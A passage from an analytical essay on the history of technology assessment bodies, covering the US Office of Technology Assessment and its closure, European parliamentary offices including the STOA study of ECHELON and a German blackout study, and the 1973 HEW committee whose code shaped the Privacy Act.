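Colin Norman, who covered the dispute for Technology Review, thought ordinary partisanship partly explained it. Kennedy was probably the most active member of the Office of Technology Assessment's board, and Holt had just lost three arguments to him. One was about a quick study of the evidence behind a proposed ban on the sweetener saccharin. She thought Kennedy wanted the study only to support his own position.

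The suspicion could damage the Office even if it was false, because a Republican who saw Kennedy's aides working there could not tell which findings were theirs. That summer Congress cut $1.6 million from the Office's budget request, leaving just over $7 million, and told the Office to reduce its staff.

Others had the opposite worry, that the Office was too responsive to Congress. Harold Brown resigned as chairman of its outside advisory council in 1976 with a letter suggesting that it was bogged down in trivial studies. He thought it was neglecting its main job of early warning. Norman pointed out that Congress usually wanted quick answers about bills already before it. Kunkle similarly argues that, throughout the Office's history, Congress controlled it so tightly that it mostly answered requests and never became an independent early-warning body.

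Russell Peterson, who followed Daddario as director, won complete control over hiring. He then neglected requests for help with immediate problems in favour of long-term research, and Congress complained about that instead. John Gibbons, a physicist who took over in 1979, kept Peterson's control over hiring but paid more attention to committees' requests. The board also stopped taking part in choosing advisory panels. Blair thought this separation was crucial to the Office's reputation for objectivity and urged anyone planning a similar body to consider it carefully.

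#### The missile defence paper

In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called Star Wars, to shoot down Soviet missiles. The Office hired Ashton Carter, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who later became Secretary of Defense, to study whether weapons in space could do so. *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (Carter, 1984) concluded that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence was too remote to be a basis for national policy. The Defense Department complained of "numerous errors" and formally asked the Office to withdraw the paper, but the Office refused.

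The Federation of American Scientists presents this refusal as the test of the rebuilt Office. It did show that the Office had the independence from the executive branch that Congress had wanted. But the paper had not gone through much of the usual procedure. Background papers did not need the board's approval, and this one, written by a single contractor, cost $29,700, just under the $30,000 the director could spend without asking the board. The Office sent it to board members on a Monday, and Senator Larry Pressler, one of the two senators who had asked for it, released it the next day. He and many others then treated it as the Office's official view.

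Warner argues from this that some of the staff put discrediting the programme ahead of balanced analysis. He points out that Carter had worked with the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed the programme. He also describes a security lapse, in which the Office published the paper without formal clearance even though Carter had seen secret material about weapons designs. After the Pentagon complained, Gibbons asked three analysts to review the paper. They praised it and advised him not to withdraw it, but Warner considered them unsympathetic to missile defence too. The Office's own advisory council told Gibbons it was dissatisfied with the study.

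So the Office of Technology Assessment was right to stand by the paper, but it had made the dispute harder for itself. In 1988 the Republican senator Jesse Helms was still citing the Office's work on missile defence as evidence of bias, although the Associated Press reported that year that the Office had largely overcome suspicion and that both parties accepted it as neutral. For its next study of missile defence, which the board had approved, the Office returned to its normal method, putting Carter on a panel with an executive from AT&T Bell Labs and a director from Sandia National Laboratories, which designs nuclear weapons.

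### Two of the Office's warnings

Carter's conclusion was right. It has no date, but it is fairly easy to score because it rules out something specific. Nobody has since built a near-perfect shield against a large nuclear attack. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archive* (2023), which is sympathetic to the programme, acknowledges that the government never deployed it, though the research contributed to today's missile defences.

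The finding shows only moderate foresight by the Office, because the Union of Concerned Scientists was also arguing against the programme at the time. The evidence that it had any influence is also weak, since the government had spent about $30 billion on the programme by 1993. The finding was a technical judgment by one physicist, so it probably did not depend on combining technical and social expertise.

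*Critical Connections* (1990), a study of how new technology was changing American communications, was closer to what Congress had created the Office to do. The Office warned that if Congress did not act decisively, it would lose the chance to make deliberate choices about these technologies, and that rapid technical change, entrenched interests and events abroad would determine the outcome instead. The warning is nearly impossible to score because the study did not define decisive action or a lost chance, so many different outcomes would fit it. One that does is that Congress did not overhaul communications law until 1996, after the web had become a business.

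The study does better when judged on whether it raised the right questions. It gave full chapters to unequal access to communications, network security, and whether different systems could work together, all of which became lasting problems. The Office also told Congress that it could not maximise all of these goals at once, and that wide access might reduce security. The analysts had to know both how networks function and what different groups want from them to see that conflict, so this is a plausible case of combining technical and social expertise.

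These two warnings don't show how often the Office was right overall. Still, its clearest success was a judgment about physics and engineering, while the largest errors in its mail and farm forecasts were about how people and businesses would behave.

### What the Office found when it reviewed itself

In 1992 Gibbons asked five staff members to assess the Office's reports. They read 18, interviewed 13 congressional aides, and paid four former aides to evaluate a dozen reports independently. The Office's programme managers had nominated the 18 as examples of good policy analysis, so the results probably overstate the quality of the Office's reports.

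The reports took 26 months on average, which is longer than the two-year life of a Congress. A member who asked for a study might have left by the time it arrived. Two reports were much quicker than the rest. One on exploring the Moon and Mars took six months, and one on the fuel economy of cars took 15. Both had an experienced project director who already knew something about the subject. Eleven of the 18 reports cost between $300,000 and $600,000.

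About three-quarters of the teams included both natural and social scientists. Outside experts thought this improved the work, but the reviewers did not test whether it led to bridging. The social analysis appears to have been thinner. Only one team in six had an economist, and the reviewers judged six of the 18 reports poor or fair at analysing the positions of affected groups.

The reports were weakest on the options, the part that was supposed to help Congress choose. On a scale of one to five, the reviewers gave them 3.8 for explaining the problem and 2.8 for the options. Most reports offered at least six options, and five offered more than twenty, but eight of the 18 had little or no analysis of what the options would cost or achieve. When the reviewers asked project directors how they had come up with the options, about half mentioned brainstorming and about half sitting and thinking.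 George Brown's complaint looks stronger given these findings, because a member who receives twenty options with no estimate of their effects still has most of the work to do.

Thirteen of the reports were about how to fix a problem, and five were about what a technology would do. The technology reports scored lower on explaining the issue (3.1 against 4.1) and on options (2.3 against 3.0). With only five of them, the difference could be chance. If it is real, the Office was worst at the early warning that the Act had called for. The reviewers guessed that current problems are easier to understand than future ones.

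Congressional aides said that a reputation for objectivity was one of the Office's chief assets. The reviewers and the former aides read ten of the same reports, and each group found lapses of objectivity in five. But they agreed on only four of the ten, two with lapses and two without, when chance alone would have produced agreement on about five. Ten reports is a small sample, but the result suggests that even careful readers could not reliably tell a biased report from a fair one. That weakens both the praise for the Office's neutrality and the accusations of bias.

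### The criticisms and the replies

In the 1990s the most common complaint was about speed. Robert Walker, the Pennsylvania Republican who chaired the House Science Committee, said that studies came out after Congress had already written the legislation. Roger Herdman, the Office's last director, admitted that this sometimes happened, but said that his analysts testified or produced interim reports when committees asked. The 1993 reviewers added that committees often made their requests too late, and that some studies had influenced laws passed about five years later. These replies are fair but don't help a member who has to vote next month. Many of the aides the reviewers interviewed would have accepted a narrower study if it came sooner.

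The complaint about cost is weaker, because the Office received roughly 1 percent of what Congress budgeted for itself and its agencies. In 1979 senators asked about contracts that had gone over budget, and the Office replied that it had changed the work as the studies developed.

Ron Packard, the California Republican who managed the 1995 spending bill in the House, argued that the Office duplicated other agencies. He said that the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions, and GAO "can do the same thing". Senator Daniel Inouye, a Hawaii Democrat, replied that each agency had its own job and would struggle to take on another. Later events support Inouye. The Congressional Research Service counts 16 technology assessments by GAO between 2002 and 2019. The Office released about 50 reports a year, a much higher rate even though many of them were short.

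Conservatives also accused the Office of bias. The journalist Donald Lambro wrote in 1980 that its studies always matched Kennedy's views. The 1993 reviewers heard no complaints that reports favoured a party, but one outside expert told them that the Office usually proposed more federal intervention and neglected market solutions. Only three of the 18 reports included an option to reduce the federal role. An office that advises Congress will tend to write about what Congress can do, but a conservative reader could reasonably see a pattern of favouring federal action.

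Richard Sclove, in a report for the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, argued that the Office was inconsistent in identifying ethical and social implications and never developed a way to draw on the informed views of ordinary people. A former staff member called the claim that citizens had no part in its work "outrageous", and nearly 5,000 outsiders took part in its panels and workshops each year. But another former staff member, Fred Wood, conceded that participation was sometimes not fairly balanced. Participation also mostly meant involving representatives of organised groups.

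Ted Stevens, an Alaska Republican and the board's vice-chairman, complained in 1988 that the Office had strayed from technology into social policy. Packard said something similar in 1995. Stevens supported the Office and regretted its closure, so his complaint shouldn't be dismissed as hostility. Some legislators were willing to take technical advice from the Office but considered social questions their own business. A new office that followed Sclove's advice would probably hear Stevens's complaint more often.

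### Whether lack of demand closed the Office

The Federation of American Scientists, which supports a new office, gives a simpler explanation for the closure: "Too few members ever used it." On this view, the Office became credible and legitimate but never salient.

The number of requests is evidence to the contrary. The Office of Technology Assessment had received 118 requests by the end of its third full year. In 1984 Frank Press, who led the National Academy of Sciences, worried that the Office had become "too popular with Congress" to spend enough time on the distant future. Ten years later Blair wrote that it often had many more requests than it could accept. Between 1985 and the 1993 review, 19 House and 16 Senate committees asked for assessments.

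Both claims can be true if demand was strong but narrow. Any member could ask for a briefing or a background paper, but requests for full assessments went through committee leaders. In January 1995 Republicans took control of the House for the first time in the Office's existence, and the Democratic chairs who had been requesting studies lost their positions. The House did not appoint its members of the new board. Republican leaders had promised to shrink government, and closing one of Congress's own agencies was a visible way to start.

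Even then the Office almost survived. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, persuaded the House to keep a smaller version inside the Library of Congress. The Librarian feared for his own budget and lobbied the Senate against the plan. The Senate Appropriations Committee voted 13 to 11 for closure, and according to Morgan, several absent Democrats who supported the Office had neglected to leave proxy votes. When negotiators from the two chambers met, a congressman who had promised to support the Office left before the vote, which ended in a tie. Under the rules, a tie meant closure.

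With slightly better luck, the Office would have continued in some form. But if most members had used it, its survival would probably not have depended on who left a meeting early. Narrow demand seems to have made the Office vulnerable, and Congress then closed it during a budget fight.

### The replacement at GAO and the 2026 bill

Congress never repealed the Technology Assessment Act, so it could reopen the Office just by funding it. The House included $6 million for this in a 2019 spending bill, but the final version had nothing. Congress had been building a substitute at GAO, beginning with a 2002 pilot study that cost up to $500,000. The study covered fingerprint scanners and other biometric technology for border security, and GAO consulted 35 outside experts for it in two meetings. In 2019 GAO created a unit called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics, with 49 analysts and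 a plan to reach 140.

With 140 staff, the unit would be nearly as large as the old Office, which Congress allowed 143 permanent staff. But twelve legislators from both parties governed the Office and had to approve each major study, whereas the GAO unit has no board of its own. As of 2020, no law specifically authorized the unit's technology assessments, and their only basis was instructions in the reports that accompany Congress's annual spending bills.

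On October 29, 2026, four Democrats and a Republican introduced H.R. 10946, which would create a Congressional Office of Technology. U.S. Representative Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026) lists artificial intelligence, fusion energy and biotechnology among the sponsors' reasons. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) adds that lobbyists for AI companies are offering Congress draft bills to regulate their own industry. Senator Bartlett made a similar complaint about expert witnesses in 1963. Fellowships already place some technologists in congressional offices, but each fellow works for one office at a time.

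*Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that the new office would have to answer questions within two weeks. That would address the complaint about speed, and it is enough time to explain a technology or summarise existing research, but not to convene a panel of people who disagree or send a draft to 100 reviewers. If the new office gave only quick answers, people would have to trust it without the process that earned the old Office its reputation. It could avoid this by also running longer studies and answering questions from work in progress, as the old Office did when its analysts testified partway through a project.

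Staffing may be harder. Scientists and engineers on leave from universities or industry could serve in the new office for up to a year. The old Office also used temporary staff, who made up about 40 percent of its researchers when it closed, but it recruited them for particular assessments. The average study took 26 months, so a visitor who stayed for one year would leave before the halfway point. Both fast studies in the 1993 review relied on directors who had been at the Office for a long time.

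The bill specifies no funding. The most recent request, $6 million, is less than a fifth of the old Office's final full-year budget, adjusted for inflation. Similar bills failed in earlier Congresses, and the sponsors introduced this one with about two months left to pass it.

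## European parliamentary offices and citizen panels

European parliaments began setting up their own assessment bodies in the 1980s, modeled on the US Office of Technology Assessment. They had far less money than Congress and made different choices about who picks the subjects, who does the research and who writes the conclusions.

| Body | Who picks the subjects | Who does the research | Who writes the conclusions |
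|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament's panel (STOA) | Members of the Parliament | Mostly outside contractors | The contractors |
| German office (TAB) | A parliamentary committee | A research institute under contract | The institute |
| Rathenau Institute, Netherlands | The institute | Mostly its own staff | Its own staff |
| Danish Board of Technology, when it holds a consensus conference | The Board | Experts who brief a panel of citizens | The citizens |

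STOA (Scientific and Technological Options Assessment) lets members of the European Parliament hire someone who has spent decades on an obscure subject. But each study then reflects the contractor's opinions and particular mix of expertise. The German arrangement is steadier because the same institute works for the same committee year after year. The institute learns what the members can use, and it can subcontract work on subjects it doesn't know.

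The Rathenau Institute is publicly funded but sets its own programme, so it can start on a subject before any politician has asked about it, which the US Office rarely managed. The drawback is that members of parliament may not be expecting the result. The Danish design differs most from the American one because experts do not draw the conclusions.

### A Danish consensus conference

The Danish Board of Technology borrowed the consensus conference from American medicine, where panels of doctors met to agree on treatments, and replaced the doctors with lay people. It held the first lay conference in 1987, on genetic engineering in industry and farming.

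The Board first appoints a planning group of people who know the subject from different perspectives. The group checks the briefing material and the list of available experts, but has no say in the verdict. The Board then advertises for participants or writes to a random sample of adults, and those interested reply with a letter about themselves. The staff choose about 15 of them who differ in age, sex, education, occupation and region and have no professional stake in the subject.

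The citizens spend two weekends preparing. They read the briefing, learn the basics, write the questions for the conference, and help choose the experts who will answer them. The conference lasts three or four days and is open to the public. The experts answer the questions, and the citizens cross-examine them. The citizens then withdraw to write a report that all of them can accept, sometimes working through the night. They read it aloud on the last day to an audience that includes politicians and journalists. The experts may then correct factual mistakes, but they cannot change the conclusions.

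A conference can pass the test for bridging technical and social expertise if the citizens ask something the experts had not considered and the answer changes the verdict. It does not pass if the citizens only restate the values they arrived with, though a legislator may still want to know those values. The outcome depends heavily on who writes the briefing and chooses the experts, since they quietly influence what the citizens think to ask.

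Europäische Akademie (2004), which reports the results of a European technology assessment project called TAMI, records two objections to involving lay people. One is that it weakens the scientific work, because good recommendations need intense collaboration between disciplines under proper quality control. The other is that a few participants cannot represent everyone who did not take part. The second objection seems right if a panel is meant to work like an opinion poll, since people who volunteer to spend several weekends on genetics are unusual. It matters less if the panel is meant to show what ordinary people conclude once they have heard the evidence, as a jury does.

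The 1987 conference is the standard example of a citizen panel influencing policy. Its panel opposed genetic engineering of animals, and the Danish parliament then excluded such work from a national biotechnology research programme. But Danish politicians were already wary of gene technology and had passed a strict law on it the year before, so they might have done the same without the panel.

### The European Parliament and ECHELON

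In 1996 Glyn Ford, a British MEP, proposed that STOA study "technologies of political control", meaning the equipment that police and security services use on civilians. The Omega Foundation, a research group in Manchester, did the work. The resulting report, *An appraisal of technologies of political control* (Wright, 1998), covered riot weapons, prisons and torture as well as surveillance, and two of its 110 pages started a dispute that lasted four years.

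They described ECHELON, a system that the US National Security Agency (NSA) ran with partners in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Its stations picked up phone calls, faxes and e-mails from commercial satellites. Computers then searched them for keywords, names and places on lists the partners exchanged.

Very little of this was new. The journalist Duncan Campbell had written about ECHELON in 1988, and Nicky Hager had described it in detail in a 1996 book based on interviews with more than 50 people. *The ECHELON Trail* (Wright 2005) says plainly that the study re-presented their findings. The study put the European Parliament's name on them. *The ECHELON Affair* (Piodi and Mombelli 2014), a history from the Parliament's own archives, calls it the first semi-official document to reveal the system. STOA discovered little, but it deserves a good deal of credit for getting legislators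 to notice something that had been in print for ten years.

#### How accurate the study was

Most of the claims about ECHELON described the situation in 1998, so scoring them means checking whether they were true then. The main claim was true. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked an archive of the agency's documents. The Intercept's *After 27 Years, Reporter Who Exposed ECHELON Finds Vindication in Snowden Archive* (2015) reports that a 2005 document in the archive confirmed ECHELON as "a system targeting communications satellites".

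STOA's 1998 study overstated the scale of NSA interception. It claimed, without giving a source, that within Europe "all email, telephone and fax communications are routinely intercepted" by the NSA. The passage is preserved in a mailing-list post (felipe, 1998, *National & International Communications Interceptions Networks*). STOA's more careful follow-up study in 1999 found that computers could not yet pick out keywords in phone conversations. According to The Intercept, the leaked archive contains no evidence that the NSA routinely scanned calls for keywords at the time.

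The rest of the surveillance chapter holds up rather well. *An Appraisal of the Technologies of Political Control* (1998), a summary that the contractor, the Omega Foundation, wrote later that year, pointed out that a mobile network has to locate a phone to connect a call. Every phone therefore leaves a record of its owner's movements, and Swiss police were already using such records. The warning is a decent example of bridging because it needed both an engineer's knowledge of the location data and a lawyer's knowledge of what police tend to ask for.

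The same summary repeated a forecast that face recognition would work on street cameras in the early 21st century, and that countries with many cameras would see it as a natural addition. British police forces began trying it in the 2010s, and the summary had singled out Britain for its hundreds of camera networks. However, "early 21st century" covers a long period, and a company had already run a trial in London by the time the summary appeared.

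The Omega Foundation warned that American remote-controlled belts that give prisoners a 50,000-volt shock might spread to Europe with little debate. In 2005 the European Union banned trade in them. The warning may have helped prevent harm, but it is harder to score because Amnesty International was also campaigning against the belts. We would need some record of the lawmakers' reasons to give the study a share of the credit.

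#### What Parliament did about it

MEPs began asking questions within months. The European Commission, the EU's executive, replied that it could not act on unofficial information. The Council, representing the member governments, said it was "not aware of the matters". In September 1998 Parliament passed a cautious resolution accepting that electronic surveillance was vital against terrorism and organised crime, but asking for democratic control over it. In July 2000, after the second STOA study and a public hearing, it appointed a temporary committee to investigate. Some members had wanted a formal committee of inquiry, but Parliament turned them down.

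Gerhard Schmid, the German Social Democrat who wrote the committee's report, told reporters during the inquiry that there was no hard proof the system existed, according to Telepolis' *Echelon hopelessly overestimated*. By July 2001 he had changed his mind. *Report on the existence of a global system for the interception* (Schmid, 2001) concluded that the existence of the network was "no longer in doubt", but that it could probably do much less than some newspapers had assumed.

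He reached this conclusion without seeing any secret information. When the committee's delegation went to Washington, the NSA, the CIA and two government departments refused to meet it. The committee relied instead on the size and type of the antennas at known bases, declassified American papers, and statements by former intelligence staff. It also used engineering knowledge to identify what the system could not do. In areas with heavy traffic, only a very small share of messages went by satellite, and the agencies had too few analysts to study most of what they collected.

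Schmid noted that satellite stations are so large that nobody can build one without the host government's consent. The report also held that a government cannot escape its duties under the European Convention on Human Rights by letting a foreign agency do the listening. Together, these points mean that Britain and Germany, which had American stations on their soil, were partly responsible for what went on there. Reaching that conclusion took expertise in both antennas and human rights law. Parliament asked both countries to allow further American interception only if it respected the Convention, but quietly dropped a recommendation that Britain explain its part in the alliance.

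Parliament adopted the resolution on September 5, 2001, by 367 votes to 159, with 34 abstentions. It called for more encryption, open-source software, proper oversight of intelligence services, and a privacy agreement with the United States. It also asked member states to pool their own interception resources, and Agence Europe used that request for its headline, *Parliament calls for a European surveillance system to be set up* (2001).

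The attacks of September 11 came six days later, and the debate stalled. When the Council and the Commission reported back in October 2002, they pointed to a new directive on privacy in electronic communications. According to Piodi and Mombelli, one MEP objected that the directive also let governments order the retention of communications data. The main legislative response to the surveillance scandal thus arguably made some surveillance easier. That November, Parliament complained that neither institution had reacted adequately.

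The NSA does not seem to have been very worried. An adviser there, writing in an in-house journal, recalled the rule against wrestling in the mud with pigs and said the agency had protected its interests throughout the affair.

#### What everyone missed

The 1998 pages on interception covered satellites and telephone networks. The 2013 disclosures were about a different system, in which the agencies collected mainly from fibre-optic cables and from American internet companies that stored their customers' messages. The 1998 pages included a warning that governments wanted to require network operators to make their systems tappable, but no prediction that people would soon hand most of their correspondence to a few firms.

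The 2001 inquiry knew that most traffic went by cable and found this reassuring, because it thought the five countries had very limited access to cables. It named Britain as the one partner with any real capability. That exception proved important, since the leaked documents showed Britain's GCHQ tapping, on an enormous scale, the cables that land there. The inquiry may well have been right about 2001, but it wrongly treated limited access as a fixed feature of the technology, when the agencies had every reason to seek access to the cables that carried most traffic.

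Parliament investigated again after Snowden. Moraes (2014), in *Report on the US NSA surveillance programme*, cites the ECHELON resolutions of 2001 and 2002 among its starting points. Parliament adopted the new resolution, again calling for effective oversight of intelligence agencies, by 544 votes to 78, with 60 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *US NSA surveillance programme, surveillance bodies in various Member States* (2014). The early warning had reached the right people fifteen years before the scandal, but they lacked power over intelligence, which member governments had kept for themselves.

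### The German study of a long power cut

TAB chose a well-known hazard, the power blackout, and tried to work out the details. The Karlsruhe institute that has run the office since 1990 carried out the study for the Bundestag's committee on education, research and technology assessment. In *Hazards and vulnerability in modern societies*, Petermann, Bradke and colleagues (2010) asked what would happen if several German states lost electricity for at least two weeks. No earlier blackout they knew of had lasted more than a few days, so they examined how long each sector's batteries, fuel and stocks would last.

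Trains stop at once, trapping passengers inside. Mobile networks overload within minutes or fail when their backup power runs out. Most petrol stations close because their pumps need electricity. Food shops are empty after a few days. Hospitals run on generators at first, but medical care largely breaks down by the end of the first week.

The most useful findings concern how one failure causes another. A hospital with a generator is less safe than it looks in isolation, because dialysis centres, nursing homes and doctors' surgeries would be closing and their patients would all go to the hospital. Germany has large fuel reserves, mostly in above-ground tanks that can fill tankers by gravity, without electricity, but it would be hard to decide where to send the tankers when nobody can telephone. Petermann and colleagues also noticed that the new digital radio network had made the emergency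 services more dependent on the grid, because its batteries lasted only two hours, while the old analogue relay stations had lasted four to eight.

These projections depend on a condition that has not been met since. The outside firm that analysed transport, telecommunications, finance and prisons assumed an even longer outage, of about six weeks, according to EBP's *Consequences of a power outage on critical infrastructures*. Two real blackouts allow at least a partial check of the projections.

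On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power around midday, and most customers had it back by the next morning. The first hours went much as the study had described. Trains stopped between stations with people on board, phone and internet service failed for many users, and shops that could not take cards asked for cash. People gathered around battery-powered radios, which TAB had expected to become one of the most important sources of news. Hospitals ran on generators and the large airports kept working at a reduced level, as the study had predicted. The study deserves only modest credit for some of these predictions, such as electric trains stopping, because they were obvious.

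The Berlin outage of January 2026 lasted longer but covered a much smaller area. On January 3, arsonists burned through high-voltage cables, and about 45,000 households in the south-west of the city lost power, some of them until January 7. The rest of Berlin still had power and could send help, so the outage did not test the study's most pessimistic argument, that in a blackout across several states, nearby areas would have no help to spare.

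The Berlin blackout exposed a gap in the summary of the TAB study. It was freezing, and for many households the worst problem was losing their heating. The summary has sections on water, food, health, transport, telecommunications, banking and prisons, but none on heating. It mentions the subject only in passing, as a cause of house fires and a hardship for prisoners. A reader would hardly have learned from it that a blackout in January is a different emergency from one in April.

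The study's most dramatic claim, that after a long outage it would be nearly impossible to prevent "a collapse of all of society", is also its weakest. Its own pages on behaviour state that researchers have not adequately studied how people act in such disasters, and that the usual assumptions about panic and apathy are questionable. Public order held in both the Iberian and Berlin blackouts, though neither lasted long enough to refute the prediction. The prediction of collapse lacks the kind of evidence behind the sector-by-sector timetable, which is based on known battery lives and fuel stocks.

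The Bundestag's response is partly documented. TAB's *A large-scale and prolonged power blackout* (2011) announced a joint public session of the research and interior committees for May 25, 2011. The transcript, the Bundestag's *Öffentliches Fachgespräch TA-Projekt „Gefährdung und Verletzbarkeit moderner Gesellschaften* (2011), lists a professor of disaster management and an official from the federal civil protection agency among the experts. The interior committee's involvement had some value because that committee dealt with civil protection and had not ordered the study. The study's proposals were specific enough to check, such as generators and a steady fuel supply for selected petrol stations, and one disaster-proof food shop for every 10,000 people. Showing that the study had influence would require tracing those proposals into later laws and budgets.

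### Evidence of influence

The TAMI project was the most systematic European attempt to define the influence of technology assessment. The European Commission funded it, and its members included the Rathenau Institute, the Danish Board of Technology, the Karlsruhe institute that runs TAB, and a committee of the European Parliament. The members split into two groups, one on methods and one on impact, which started separately and later criticised each other's results.

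The impact group identified three kinds of effect an assessment can have: raising knowledge, forming opinions or attitudes, and starting action. The ECHELON study did all three, although the action consisted mostly of an inquiry and some resolutions. For the power-cut study, there is good evidence only that it raised knowledge. A more typical example of action, on a small scale, followed TAB's report on technologies that help disabled people at work. In February 2011, Green members of the Bundestag based a formal question to the government on it.

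This classification helps people avoid judging every study by whether a law changed. It also suits assessment offices, since almost any report that somebody reads counts as raising knowledge. Most of TAMI's members worked in such offices and had an interest in a generous definition, but they openly asked whether technology assessment improves policy enough to deserve public money. They also pointed out that whoever commissions a study does not commit in advance to its results, so those running a project have to establish its authority themselves. Schmid, by then a vice-president of the European Parliament, wrote the preface shortly after the other EU institutions had done very little with his own report.

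Other countries had copied the Danish Board's consensus conferences, but in late 2011 a new Danish government removed the Board from the 2012 budget to save money. In 2012 it became an independent foundation, which has to find paying clients for its projects, many of them funded by the EU. The Board may have been easy to cut because a citizens' verdict is addressed to parliament and the public as a whole, so no particular committee loses much when the verdicts stop. In Germany, committees order studies themselves and would notice at once if one were not delivered.

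## Public committees of scientists, lawyers and lay members

A government that wants advice on one contested technology can appoint a committee instead of setting up a permanent office. It chooses the mix of members and sets a deadline for recommendations. The committee usually dissolves once it has reported, so its influence depends on whether its recommendations become law and who enforces that law. The US Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee was an exception because it reviewed experiments for decades.

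| | US data committee | Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee | Warnock Committee, UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1972–73 | 1974–2019 | 1982–84 |
| Members | 25, from computing, law, social services, state politics and private life | Scientists at first, lay members later | 16, from medicine, science, law, religious groups and lay life |
| Method | Heard more than 100 witnesses | Reviewed proposed experiments in public | Took evidence and wrote a report |
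| Power | Advice to a cabinet secretary | Advice to a research agency, whose director decided | Advice to ministers, including a plan for a licensing authority |

### The 1973 data committee

In 1972 Elliot Richardson, who ran the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW), appointed 25 people to study the effects of keeping personal records on computers. HEW ran Social Security and helped pay for state welfare, so the committee was partly examining the department that had appointed it. Frances Grommers, a physician, chaired the committee until January 1973, when Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the Rand Corporation, took over. The other members included the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, the Harvard law professor Arthur Miller, two state legislators, a union official, managers of large data systems, and a few private citizens.

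HEW's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (1973) admits that most of the committee's members probably felt no urgency at first. Some expected better access controls to prevent any trouble. Their views converged as they listened to witnesses from more than 50 organisations. This is the committee's own account, but it is believable because several members ran the kind of system they ended up criticising.

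One of the committee's examples was the National Driver Register, a federal file of people who had lost their driving licences in any state. States sent in the names of new applicants, and the computer produced about 5,000 possible matches a day. Staff cut these to about 500, of which roughly a quarter still pointed to the wrong person. So about 125 people a day might have to prove that no state had taken away their licence, and at least one state put the whole burden of proof on them. The committee seems to have combined technical and social expertise here. It considered the error rate, which an engineer could have calculated, together with the burden of proof, which a lawyer could have objected to, and saw that easy searching had led states to check every applicant instead of only suspicious cases.

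The committee proposed a federal Code of Fair Information Practice based on five principles:

- No organisation may keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret.
- People must be able to find out what information a record contains about them and how the organisation uses it.
- People must be able to stop an organisation from using information for a new purpose without their consent.
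- People must be able to correct or amend a record about themselves.
- Any organisation that holds or uses personal records must make sure they are reliable enough for their intended use, and must take precautions against misuse.

The code would have covered companies as well as government and let people sue anyone who broke it. None of the principles depends on a particular kind of machine, which is probably one reason they remain useful.

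#### Identity numbers and linked records

The committee was most worried about the Social Security number. The government had introduced it in 1936 to keep track of workers' earnings, but other agencies adopted it to identify taxpayers in 1961, military personnel in 1967 and bank customers in 1972. It was also a poor identifier, since more than 4.2 million people had two or more numbers, and some people used a number that wasn't theirs. In 1938 shops sold wallets with a sample card inside, and many buyers assumed that the number on the card was their own. In 1943 employers reported 5,755 workers under that number.

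The committee warned that if use of the number kept spreading, organisations would have more reason to link their records and give more people access to them. That condition was soon met, when Congress in 1976 allowed states to use the number for taxes, welfare and driving licences. The committee was more cautious about timing than the 1982 mail report. It called the prospect of a "master file" that could produce a dossier on nearly everybody "currently remote", because unrelated files were hard to merge and few organisations could afford to try.

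The committee was less accurate about security. It thought most leaks came from employees who had permission to see the data, and that proper defences would keep out all but the best-equipped intruders. The point about employees was sound, but the committee did not foresee thefts on the scale that networks later allowed. In 2017 hackers took the records of about 147 million people, including Social Security numbers, from the credit bureau Equifax.

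Others had also reached the committee's main conclusion. A National Academy of Sciences project had opposed a universal identifier in 1972, and official inquiries in Canada and Sweden had raised similar concerns. The committee therefore deserves credit mainly for turning these concerns into rules.

#### The Privacy Act and its later use

Congress passed the Privacy Act in December 1974, four months after the Watergate scandal forced President Nixon to resign. The Department of Justice states that Congress relied on the committee's report in drafting it. That is much better evidence of influence than exists for most reports by assessment offices. Watergate would probably have led to some kind of privacy law without the report, but Congress rushed to finish this one in the last week of its session, and a set of principles that was already worked out must have helped.

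The Act was narrower than the committee's code because it applied to federal agencies but not to most private companies. It also restricted use of the Social Security number less than the committee had wanted, since agencies that already required the number could continue to do so.

The committee's fears came closer to reality in 2025, when President Trump signed an order to eliminate "information silos" between agencies. Brookings' *Privacy under siege* (2025) describes reports that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team first led by Elon Musk, might be trying to build a central government database. Fortune (2025) covers a dispute over DOGE's access to Social Security records, which the administration said it needed to find fraud. A district judge called the effort a "fishing expedition" and restricted DOGE's access, but the Supreme Court allowed it while the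 case continued. The 1973 committee had described a small version of this problem, in which a state agency compared welfare recipients' declared earnings with their employers' reports and announced widespread "apparent fraud" that the comparison could not support.

In June 2026 another federal judge ordered DOGE and several agencies to stop centralising citizens' data for an executive order on elections. She found that their changes to a database for checking citizenship had violated the Privacy Act and two other laws, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Voter Info Centralization Blocked as Privacy Breach* (2026). So the committee's work still gave people some protection after 53 years. But the agencies had changed the database before she ruled, and she could act only because somebody had sued.

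### The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

Recombinant DNA is made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. The Institute of Medicine's *Historical and Policy Timelines for Recombinant DNA Technology* (2014) dates the first published example to 1972. Some leading researchers held off on further work because they feared that altered viruses might cause cancer. In 1974 a group of prominent biologists asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to appoint a committee to study the hazards, find ways to contain them, and write guidelines. NIH established the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) on October 7, 1974, according to its *About Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)*, and first chose technical experts for these technical tasks.

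In February 1975 about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether experiments with recombinant DNA should resume. Nearly all were scientists, though the organisers also invited a few lawyers and some journalists. They agreed that most work could go ahead if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger. The organisers had kept weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. This made agreement easier, but the genetic alteration of people later caused the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) more trouble than any other use of the technology.

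#### The early fears

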